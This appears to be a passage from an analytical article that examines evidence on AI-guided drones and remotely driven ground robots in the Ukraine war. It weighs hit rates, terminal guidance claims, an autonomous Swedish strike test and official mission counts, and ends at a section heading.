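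Soldiers told Miller that they also used the drone for reconnaissance, because it could find and track targets with its own computer vision and "fly even under jamming". Their account concerns the functions that were missing in Ukraine, but it doesn't include how many of the 17 flights encountered jamming, how strong the jamming was, or whether it affected the control link as well as satellite navigation. Grosswald calls the Lithuanian ranges the closest peacetime substitute for conditions over Ukraine. They may be, but jamming there is subject to peacetime rules that don't restrict Russian forces in Ukraine.

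It is also unclear what counted as a hit. Army Recognition calls the 15 hits "kills", but some engagements in the exercise were simulated, and no account describes the targets or says how far from them a near miss was.

Miller said that Helsing attended "in force with their hardware and software engineers". Engineers on site can fix in minutes a fault that would stop a crew near Pokrovsk from flying for the rest of the day. But Helsing told DW in January that its staff were also testing the drone with soldiers at the front, so the engineers' presence doesn't fully explain the better score.

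### Comparing 5 in 14 with 15 in 17

The hit rate was 36% in the Ukrainian result and 88% in the Lithuanian one. Wilson's formula, a common approximation for small samples, gives 95% confidence intervals of 16 to 61% and 66 to 97%. The exact method gives wider intervals of 13 to 65% and 64 to 99%. These overlap slightly, so it is better to test the difference directly.

Together the two sets have 31 attempts and 20 hits. Suppose that the drone was equally good in both places, so that chance alone decided which of the 31 attempts were the 20 hits. The probability that five or fewer of them would fall among the 14 Ukrainian attempts is

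$$\frac{\binom{14}{5}\binom{17}{15}+\binom{14}{4}\binom{17}{16}+\binom{14}{3}\binom{17}{17}}{\binom{31}{20}} \approx 0.0034$$

or about one in 290. If we also count equally unlikely results in Lithuania's disfavour, the probability is about 0.7%, or one in 150. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, although its size is very uncertain. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 to 74 percentage points.

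The real uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests, because the Ukrainian flights probably shared crews, launchers and software and so weren't independent.

The calculation also doesn't show why the rates differ. Between the two sets of flights, the HX-2 gained working software and at least half a year of repairs, American soldiers replaced Ukrainian ones, and the drone no longer faced a Russian army trying to stop it. The two counts may also have followed different rules, since a Ukrainian "deployment" could include an attack that the crew broke off. Any of these differences could account for much of the 52-point gap. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

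To separate these factors, someone would have to hold some of them fixed. The Ukrainians could fly the Lithuanian version at the front and score it by the Lithuanian rules, or the Americans could fly the 2025 version at Pabradė. The first test would be far more useful, and may already have happened many times without anyone publishing the results.

### The dispute over orders

On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders for the HX-2. Germany pays for the drones and, according to the leaked presentation, planned no further order until Ukraine expressed interest.

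Helsing replied the same day that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, and that the unit that had tested it wanted over 1,000 more. The drone had approval for front-line use and a place in the Ukrainian army's central ordering system. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, a spokesperson called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified". The German ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, but this has little bearing on whether the contents were right. Ukraine said it does not comment on classified information.

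Both accounts could be true, because units can request a drone even if their government has signed no new contract, and deliveries can continue under an old one. According to The Defense Post, Helsing said the Ukrainian army had ordered more than 1,000 drones, but in its press release the company claimed only that a unit had requested them.

Because Germany pays for the drones, a request for them is weaker evidence of quality than a purchase would be. It is still some evidence, because crews risk their lives to fly them and have other drones to choose from. A unit that could launch only a quarter of its HX-2s from the catapult would be unlikely to want 1,000 more, unless it thought the problem was easy to fix or the 25% figure was wrong.

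Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, has a mixed record. Ukraine had received about half of the 4,000 it was due, and some 40% of those delivered were still in storage in November 2025, according to the presentation. Critics in Ukraine called the HF-1 expensive and ineffective. The two sides were converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2, a switch that Helsing says they had planned from the start. But Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of the unit that DW visited, said that the HF-1 had improved after a poor start and now hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk.

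### Deliveries and combat use in 2026

Helsing announced in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine, and by January 2026 it was delivering several hundred a month. The factory's capacity in July 2025 was 450 a month, at which rate 6,000 would take a little over a year. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал still doubted, in *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) ("An alternative to Starlink or a marketing ploy"), that the company could produce enough.

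The drones were in combat by spring. In March, UNITED24 Media's *Russia Complains German AI-Powered HX-2 Drones Are Now Hunting Targets* covered complaints about them on Russian channels, which had no reason to promote a German product. The crew that DW visited that month abandoned one deployment because of cloud, but later showed video of a hit on a truck from the next. Its commander said that the HX-2, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare, although the launch announcement had described its resistance as "full".

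The soldiers who gave the figure of about 80%, whom Draft IDF identifies as members of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, blamed the other 20% on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss. The figure therefore counts at least some bad launches as failures, which makes it more impressive. But the soldiers attributed none of the failures to drones being shot down by Russian troops or missing their targets, so they were probably giving a rough impression rather than reading from a log.

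They also didn't say how many flights the 80% was based on. Eight hits in ten flights would give a 95% confidence interval of 44 to 97%, and 80 in 100 would give 71 to 87%. But if the 80% is roughly right, it suggests that the HX-2 can do well against a real enemy, and that the version or the crews' experience contributed a lot to the bad results of 2025.

More recent reports are even more favourable, and also come mostly from the industry. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who says that Ukrainian forces have flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. Demand is growing near the Russian border, where drones that depend on Starlink satellite internet can't operate. The source calls Ukrainian soldiers "our end-users", which suggests that he or she works for a supplier.

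Helsing also told Rozouvan that the HX-2 had a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of European Defence Agency tests in Portugal, which ended on 14 October. The tests included moving targets and complete loss of satellite navigation, which makes them a fair trial of the drone's map-reading camera. But in Ukraine the link that carries video and commands failed, and Helsing did not say whether anyone had jammed that link during the tests.

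In November, the HX-2 hit tanks at Lithuania's Rūdninkai range while the German army chief watched (Mukhina, *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons*, 2026). Even so, the German government has so far placed firm orders only for the drones used in qualification tests, and it may buy the rest only after the HX-2 passes them (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026).

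When DW asked Helsing in late April for the current hit rate in Ukraine, the company did not give one, saying that too few drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. If the industry source is right about thousands of missions, enough have now flown. Even 2,000 strike missions would be enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, provided hits were counted consistently.

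## Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine

Some of the first HX-2s may have reached Ukraine without terminal guidance, but much cheaper drones now have it. Russia and Ukraine both announced self-guiding drones in 2023, and by early 2024 observers doubted that either side's worked well. By the summer of 2026, Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance were attacking Russian supply convoys far behind the front. In three years, self-guiding drones had come much closer to performing as promised, though mostly in steering toward a target that a person had already found.

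### The last few hundred metres

A piloted drone often loses its link in the final dive, partly because the ground blocks the signal. The drone is also farthest from its pilot at that point, which weakens the signal, and it is often closest to enemy jammers.

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the video is still good. A computer on the drone stores the target's appearance, finds the target in each video frame, and steers the drone toward it, even if the target moves. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous systems, says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds.

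Terminal guidance can't help a drone that loses its video link before the pilot has marked the target, for example 2 km away. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, cites the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch.

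Someone also has to find the target and decide that it is an enemy vehicle rather than a decoy, a wreck or a friendly truck. If the pilot marks an inflatable tank, the drone will fly into it. Darkness, smoke, fog and foliage can also break the lock after the pilot has marked the target. Cheap cameras make it harder to find, identify and track targets. "Jack", a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection quickly becomes less reliable when the target is only a few pixels across.

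### The Lancet and Saker announcements

In autumn 2023, many reports said that Russia and Ukraine had both deployed small drones that could identify targets and home in on them. Russia's was a version of the Lancet, a loitering munition, and Ukraine's was the Saker Scout. About four months later, Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* reviewed the evidence and found that neither seemed to have had a measurable effect on the war.

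The evidence against the Lancet came mainly from videos. Since autumn 2023, Russian channels had been posting recordings of Lancet operators' screens, which often showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed that neither the box nor the words appeared in any video from the previous two weeks or so. He concluded that Russia had released the target-locking software too early and withdrawn it. Samuel Bendett thought this was accurate. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought it looked about right but doubted that anyone could confirm it independently.

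This evidence is clever but thin, because Russian units choose which videos to post and could have removed the overlay from the recordings while still using the software. The earlier videos also couldn't show whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. Footage from late January 2024, described by ISW, is harder to dismiss. It shows a Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One video isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but this one is consistent with Hambling's account.

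Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the Saker Scout was supposed to be able to find a target and decide to attack it without a person intervening. She found it hard to tell from the reports whether it could do this, and was "definitely on the skeptical side".

The Lancet's software seems to be working again. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* summarises an article from around the end of 2024 in which Hambling judged that the problems with the lock "now seem to have been solved". Hambling had reported the withdrawal himself, so he is unlikely to have said this out of enthusiasm for the Lancet. He also estimated that about a third of Lancet attacks used the lock. Either many Lancets still lacked the software or their crews often preferred not to use it.

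### Higher hit rates and mixed reviews

In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, which in its account includes the final approach, had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

These figures are rough and not quite consistent. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is about right from a starting rate of 20%, but from 10% it would be seven- or eightfold. CSIS also says one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, which implies a starting rate of 11 to 12.5%. The numbers look like several people's estimates rather than the result of one count.

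The commander of the National Guard drone unit Typhoon, who goes by "Michael", was less impressed. His unit had tried the software "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, because it could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. Locking on was especially difficult in summer. Developers claimed an 80% hit rate, but Michael said a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could achieve the same.

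In the remarks Euromaidan Press quotes, Michael said only that the best pilots can match the developers' figure, although the article's headline says human pilots "remain superior". Even if he is right, the software could still greatly improve other pilots' hit rates. If a good pilot hits 80% of the time and a tired or hastily trained one hits 15%, software that brings the second pilot up to 80% is very valuable to an army that is short of people. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

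Few crews had such drones at that point. The Ukrainian government ordered a first batch of 3,000 drones with machine vision in November 2024. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among Ukraine's purchases that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones built. Bondar cautioned that the true number of AI-enhanced drones might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

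Breaking Defense calculated that this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is far too high for a fleet of the same size. If half the drones hit three or four times as often and the other half hit as often as before, total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5, which would still be a very large change for one year.

The Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years and called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but crews struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving targets. These complaints deserve considerable weight because manufacturers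 have an incentive to praise their own technology.

The same maker said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Much of the gap is probably due to camera quality, since most FPV drones have low-resolution cameras. The CSIS average is too high for the cheapest drones.

Meanwhile, both armies had adopted fibre-optic drones as a simpler way to avoid jamming. These drones don't need machine-vision software, and their effectiveness against camouflaged targets depends on how well their pilots can spot them. ISW reports that both sides focused on producing more of these drones while they waited for machine vision to mature.

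### Wide use by 2026

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. If ISW was right about June, most of the growth in FPV drones must have come in the second half of 2025. From spring 2026, the middle-strike drones attacked Russian supply convoys in a zone extending about 240 km behind the front.

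Axe contrasts this with the experience of Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay came away "a bit disillusioned" and wrote that standard FPV drones were highly susceptible to jamming. Axe believes terminal guidance has since largely solved that problem.

Videos of successful strikes are poor evidence of a hit rate, because soldiers seldom post their misses. But the pattern of success matches what sceptical users and makers had said earlier. Michael had expected the software to be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of soldiers on roads, and ISW's manufacturer had said that it already worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. A truck on a road far behind Russian lines is an easier target than a camouflaged tank in a forest. It stands out from its background and is unlikely to be Ukrainian, so the crew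 avoids two of the hardest problems, finding the target and telling friend from enemy.

Terminal guidance has also spread among short-range drones. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. Its maker, The Fourth Law, showed NPR a test in a field outside Kyiv. A company pilot marked a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the controls, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

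Other Ukrainian drones were weak against moving targets in May 2025, so hitting one in this test suggests some progress. But the company chose the car, the track and the pilot for the demonstration, and a moving car on a dirt road is among the easier targets to follow. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He was presumably speaking loosely, since even perfect guidance could raise the hit rate only tenfold for a drone that already hits 10% of the time.

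It is much harder to say how many guided drones are in use. Axe notes that Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but those totals include drones without guidance. Auterion makes a small flight computer that can steer a drone toward a target its operator has selected. The company says it will supply Ukraine with 50,000 of these computers, according to Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield*. Those deliveries are only promised, and some of the computers may sit in storage or on drones that never fly.

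The growing use of fibre-optic drones suggests that jamming is further from solved than Axe believes. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now account for 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard would have had much less reason to switch to cables if terminal guidance had fully solved jamming for short-range drones. A cable protects the link for the whole flight, while terminal guidance helps only at the end. No drone can drag a cable for 240 km, so terminal guidance has less competition at long range.

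### What an 80% hit rate counts

Crews often switch on terminal guidance only after the drone has reached the target area, so a hit rate measured from that point excludes drones lost on the way. Hambling estimated that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets. If a unit launches 100 drones, and 30 lose their link on the way and another 20 lose it during the final dive, terminal guidance can save only the 20 that lose it during the dive.

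| | Piloted throughout | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 100 |
| Link still working when the target comes into view | 70 | 70 |
| Complete the final approach | 50 | 70 |
| Hit | 20 | 56 |
| Hits per launch | 20% | 56% |
| Hits per drone with the target in view | 29% | 80% |

These numbers are invented to show the effect, except for the half lost to jamming. Guidance makes a drone 2.8 times as likely to hit, whether counted from launch or from when the target comes into view. But comparing the 80% for guided drones with the 20% for piloted ones would give a fourfold improvement.

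CSIS's figures may contain some of this mixing, since people in different jobs supplied them. A success rate of 70 to 80% per launch would mean that at most 30% of drones failed for any reason, including jamming on the way, bad weather and faulty parts. That is possible if most losses used to happen in the final dive, but it would be remarkable for cheap drones near the front. The figure is much easier to believe as a success rate for drones that get close enough to lock on.

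The table also assumes that the software can lock onto every target, which was not the case in Michael's tests. If it could lock on only half the time and pilots flew the other attacks by hand, the 100 drones would score 38 hits instead of 56, though the hit rate for guided attacks would still be 80%. Crews will tend to use guidance against targets that suit it, so a high rate may partly reflect easy targets.

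Most of the published figures measure something other than hits per launch:

| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian developers, around the end of 2024 | 80% hit rate | Hits, with no stated denominator |
| Officials and makers interviewed by CSIS | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Successful "engagements", with strikes inside a "reasonable radius" |
| Lancelot Systems, a German company | Over 80% "certainty" | The software's confidence when it labels a vehicle in an image |
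| Auterion | 50,000 modules | Promised deliveries |
| Ukrainian government, November 2024 | 3,000 drones | A first order |
| National Guard drone commander | "Quite inconclusive" | A couple of tests |

The Lancelot figure is the easiest to misread, because it is the software's confidence that it has recognised a target. The company's founder, Merlin Hipp, showed Euromaidan Press pictures of Russian vehicles on a computer, with a percentage above each vehicle that was lower for those in the background and reached 90% for some in the foreground. A confidence of 80% can be taken to mean that the software is right 80% of the time only if someone has checked its answers against the truth. Even then, it would not measure how often the drone hits the vehicles it recognises.

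### Finding and identifying targets

The most negative accounts from soldiers concern target detection, which comes before the final approach. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press, in an article from late 2025 or early 2026, that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones had regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The officer said the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks, but it "still misses quite a lot of stuff". He expected this to improve with time.

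Some other sources rate the software more highly. CSIS says that it counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026) ("Found it, hit it") quotes someone marvelling that the AI sees a target from a kilometre away when a person may not see it at all. But Breaking Defense wrote in 2024 that decoys fool machine vision even more easily than they fool people. The officer's account is probably the best, because he had seen the software miss real targets and was criticising his own service's equipment. Still, all the accounts could be true, since software may spot a distant truck that a tired pilot overlooks but miss a tank under a net that the pilot would notice.

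False alarms matter as much as misses, and developers can usually trade one for the other by changing how sure the software must be before it marks something. In another invented example, a drone flies over 1,000 objects, ten of which are enemy vehicles. Its software correctly marks nine of the vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of the other objects, or about 20, so more than two thirds of its marks are wrong. A pilot choosing the target can dismiss a false mark after a glance at the screen, but without a pilot, the drone may be wasted on the wrong object or may kill a civilian or friendly soldier.

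The enemy can also change how its equipment looks. After Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Russia painted aircraft differently and laid tyres on them, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. The aim was to confuse software that compares camera images with stored ones. Snow can also confuse such software if developers trained it only on images of bare ground.

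In most accounts, a person still picks the target. After more than a dozen interviews, Euromaidan Press concluded that weapons able to navigate and to detect, select and strike targets without a pilot did not yet exist. "Jack" said that everyone was experimenting but nobody had "cleanly" solved the problems of reliability and identification.

ISW relayed reports in 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 experimental swarm drones a day, in groups of two to six, which selected their own targets and did not need an operator to approve the strike. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert had observed the drones in May. If the reports were right, the Euromaidan Press conclusion was too strong, at least for tests in combat. Outsiders can learn a lot about a drone's parts from its wreck, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone approved the attack.

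### A Swedish drone that chose its own target

In September 2026, technology sites reported that a Swedish drone had chosen a target by itself and bombed it. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) included the claim that the drones "require no human input and zero external comms". The drone was the ALMA, a cheap attack drone that BAE Systems Bofors is developing, and its software came from the start-up Scaleout Systems.

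Internetua's *Без втручання людей* (2026) ("Without human intervention"), which retells TechRadar's report, reports that the drone crossed a snowy test range, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. Nobody intervened during the flight. This goes well beyond terminal guidance and fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

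The headline left out that people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it, and that a pilot stood by throughout while the drone kept a continuous link to the ground. Amir's (2026) headline for *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* does mention that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The flight had taken place eight months earlier, in January, a date that 24 Канал also gives. BAE's press release about the three-day event didn't mention the hit.

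The pilot was a sensible precaution for a drone carrying explosives, and the software apparently didn't need one. But since the link stayed up, the flight doesn't show how the drone behaves under jamming. The map may have mattered even more. If it marked the area where the drone was allowed to attack, and every vehicle there was a permitted target, then people had already separated friend from enemy, and the software only had to rank the vehicles in that area.

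Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, could choose its own targets before the Swedish drone did. It can find and attack radars whose locations were unknown at launch. Finding a silent vehicle with a camera, as the Swedish drone had to, is harder than finding a radar, which reveals its position by transmitting.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a test at Karlskoga that winter. It names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different targets, including a missile launcher and a radar vehicle, so it may describe another flight. It places the test "deep in the Swedish arctic", although Karlskoga is about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. It also says the drone flew without "GPS-assisted handholding", but later lists GPS drift among the sources of error in the drone's position estimates, which suggests that the drone was using satellite navigation.

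Scaleout acknowledges that its detection software had trouble in heavy fog, but it doesn't give the number of runs. If the drone in the press reports attacked once and hit once, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. The press reports could have been the same if the drone had missed nine times before the reported hit.

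## Ground robots on the Ukrainian front

Ukraine used ground robots for more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, but people still drive nearly all of these robots by remote control. A robot taking ammunition to a trench may have to cross mud, craters and rubble for hours, whereas terminal guidance has to steer a flying drone through empty air for less than a minute.

### What the robots do

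Drones have made it extremely dangerous for soldiers to move near the front. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes a "kill zone" dozens of kilometres deep on both sides of the line. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units are often only 50 to 60% staffed.

Most of the robots are low carts on wheels or tracks. They carry ammunition, water and food to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, with typical loads of 200 to 300 kg, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). Others lay or clear mines, tow back broken robots, or carry jammers and machine guns. The Ukrainian company Tencore makes one of the best-known models, the TerMIT, which looks like a small tank without a turret. Tencore's chief executive says a single TerMIT laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before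 Russian FPV drones destroyed it.

Major Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an officer in the army's unmanned systems command, gives figures of 47% for supply and evacuation, 25% for engineering and 12% for combat, but it isn't clear what these are percentages of. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s ground drones are ushering in a new era* treats them as shares of robots, while The Insider treats the first two as shares of missions. If The Insider is right, the official counts, which cover only supply and evacuation, leave out more than half of the robots' missions.

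Ground robots carry out only "a very small portion" of lethal attacks, a representative of the Ukrainian armed forces told Janes, although armed missions get most of the attention. In April 2026, for example, President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, 2026).

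### Who does the driving

Human operators control ground robots remotely on almost every mission. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the robots therefore don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. An operator from the 33rd Mechanized Brigade told Frontliner, in *Supply shortages and drone threats*, that he sees only through the front camera, so he can see the road but not attack drones approaching from above.

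The Droid TW 12.7, an armed robot, became famous for holding a road junction for about 45 days in 2025. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) explains that drones overhead spotted Russian movements and relayed the information to the robot's remote operator. The Insider adds that the crew sent the robot out each morning and brought it back each evening. The robot therefore worked about 45 daytime shifts under human control, which is good evidence of its durability but provides little information about autonomy.

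Nobody has published the share of ground robot missions driven by software, but Tencore's sales give a rough idea. By November 2026 the company had delivered just over 20 of its AI driving modules to combat units and had 210 more scheduled. Together, these would equip less than 1% of the 25,000 ground robots the defence ministry had planned to contract in the first half of the year. Other makers may have their own software, but the overall share of missions is probably still very small.

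### The count of completed missions

The best figures on the use of ground robots come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's combat data system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August, for a total of about 112,000 since the start of the year.

| Measure | Figure | Source | Counting rule |
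|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and evacuation missions, January to August 2026 | About 112,000 | Defence ministry, from DELTA | Completed missions that units documented and the system verified |
| Failed or abandoned missions | No public count | | |
| Ukrainian robots lost by 1 April 2026 | At least 207 | Oryx and Válka.online, cited by The Insider | A published photo or video of each loss |
| Russian robots lost by 1 April 2026 | At least 71 | The same | The same |
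| Survival of a supply robot near Pokrovsk | Two sorties on average | The Insider | Not stated |
| Losses by cause | No public count | | |

ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) describes the rule behind the mission count. DELTA awards a unit "e-points" for a completed mission once the result is verified, and none for a failed one. The unit can spend the points on new robots.

In November 2025, the 1st Separate Medical Battalion needed seven attempts to evacuate one badly wounded soldier and lost six robots in the first six. The seventh robot hit a mine and came under drone attack, but it covered 64 km, 37 of them on a damaged wheel, and the soldier survived in its armoured capsule. DELTA's rule would count this as one completed mission, which hides the fact that only one in seven attempts succeeded.

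Some of the growth in missions also comes from more units reporting. According to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units reporting completed missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. Judging by the total of 50,000, that period ended at about the start of June. If the two figures are for January and May, units averaged 64 missions each in January and 61 in May, so the increase between those months came entirely from additional units. Some of these units had presumably just received robots, while others may have been using them for months without reporting it. The ministry's August figures don't include the number of units, so the later growth can't be broken down this way.

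The points give units a reason to report every success, and perhaps to split one load into two trips. But the checks seem to have some effect, since the ministry first gave July's total as 19,969 in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) and later lowered it to 19,940. The totals are probably a fair count of deliveries, but a unit can't use them to estimate how likely its next delivery is to arrive.

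### Robots lost, and why

The two best figures on losses differ widely. Ukrainian robots completed about 24,500 recorded missions from January to March 2026. Even if all 207 photographed losses had happened in those three months, that would be one loss for every 119 missions. The other figure comes from near Pokrovsk, where a robot lasted two missions.

The photo count is certainly too low, because a robot destroyed at night may never appear in a published video. The Pokrovsk figure comes from one of the most dangerous parts of the front and would be far too high for the rest. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a soldier whose unit used one TerMIT for 18 sorties in a month. If each sortie carried a one-in-two risk of losing the robot, the chance of completing 18 would be about one in 262,000. The article also cites an officer who says that in some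 conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. The risk varies widely from place to place, so a national average would be of limited use to a unit even if someone published it.

The Insider takes the 207 Ukrainian and 71 Russian losses as evidence that Ukraine uses far more robots. That is very likely true, but the ratio also depends on how often each side films and publishes its successes.

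A mission can succeed even if the robot is lost. War on the Rocks suggests judging ground robots mainly by how many hours of danger they spare people, and notes that a robot destroyed after an evacuation may have been worth losing. Going by The Insider's figures, one robot costs a little under $10,000 to buy and deploy. If it makes two deliveries before a drone destroys it, each delivery costs about $5,000 in hardware, which a commander may gladly pay to avoid sending two soldiers.

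No count of the causes of failure is available, so the only evidence is the accounts of people who operate the robots. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, Nazar, who commands a ground robot unit in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, says many models do well in trials and then fail on their first combat mission. He blames overheating electronics, weak parts and the region's heavy black soil, which clogs wheels and tracks after rain. About 150 models are in use, and he considers many of them unsuitable for the front.

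Lost links are another common problem. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* gives a first-hand account of a bomb-disposal team whose robot missions failed most often because the robot lost its signal around buildings and ditches. The team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. Buildings also disrupted the Uran-9's signal in Syria, though it was a different robot doing a different job.

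Even a complete list of causes of failure would be hard to interpret because one problem often leads to another. DW reporters followed a night of deliveries by Ukraine's Kara-Dag Brigade. One robot, called Dream, stopped halfway because of an enemy drone. After about an hour in the open, it came under attack and its cargo caught fire. The other deliveries arrived. A tally would list the cause of Dream's failure as enemy action and leave out the long wait. Similarly, if a robot gets stuck in mud or loses its signal and a drone then finds it, the video will show only the strike.

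Some robot losses are probably avoidable. An interviewee in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, which gives Russian drone crews time to learn it. A manufacturer says in the same article that ground robot operators, unlike drone pilots, have no simulators to train on.

### Why driving is harder than flying

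A drone flying above the trees has little to hit, but a ground vehicle has to assess every metre of its path. Tall grass may hide a tree stump, a puddle may be 5 cm deep or 50, and a camera can't measure how soft the mud is.

Holes are especially hard to see from a low vehicle. If a camera is at height $h$ and the near edge of a hole of width $w$ is at distance $d$, the camera can see only about the top $wh/d$ of the hole's far wall. A camera 1 m above the ground and 10 m from a hole half a metre wide sees about 5 cm of the wall. A shallow rut and a deep crater of that width therefore look nearly the same until the robot is very close, while a drone looking straight down can see the bottom of both.

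The routes also take hours to complete, though not all of them are long. Lowy's 18 sorties took 88.5 hours, an average of nearly five hours each. Small risks add up over such a trip. To use an invented figure, a robot with a 2% chance of getting stuck on each kilometre would complete a 30 km route only 55% of the time.

Unlike aircraft, ground vehicles can stop without crashing, so a self-driving car that can't handle a situation can pull over and wait for help. At the front, however, a stationary robot is an easy target, and soldiers may have to reach it on foot. Frontliner describes soldiers covering several kilometres under threat of drone attack to free a robot from the mud.

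RAND also raises the problem of where to put the computer. A powerful onboard computer makes the robot more expensive, which matters when it may survive only a few trips. Processing the data elsewhere saves that money but requires a radio link, which autonomy is supposed to make less necessary.

### Relays, cables and escort drones

Units have several ways to keep a remotely driven robot connected. Relays pass the signal around hills and buildings, and a drone can carry a relay above them. Satellite internet, mostly Starlink, removes the range limit, though Lowy reports that crews still need radio backups. Some robots trail a fibre-optic cable, as many drones do, but the cable can break.

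Russia's experience shows how much ground robots depend on their communications link. In February 2026, unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine stopped working, and most Russian units had to go back to radio. Alexei Chadayev, who runs a Russian drone development centre, said robots then regularly lost their signal in any low ground. He acknowledged that Russian use of ground robots had declined while Ukraine's was growing, and he also blamed bureaucracy and commanders' fear of losing expensive equipment. Some Russian operators now have to stay close to their robots, which puts them in danger.

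Drones also fly above the robots to watch for threats that the driver can't see on camera. Sometimes the passengers keep watch. When the Lava regiment evacuated three wounded men on one robot in winter, the wounded men watched the sky for Russian drones and wiped mud and ice off the camera.

These methods work well enough for thousands of missions a month, but most need extra equipment or people, so units want a robot that can keep driving when the link fails.

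### Tencore's 17-hour route

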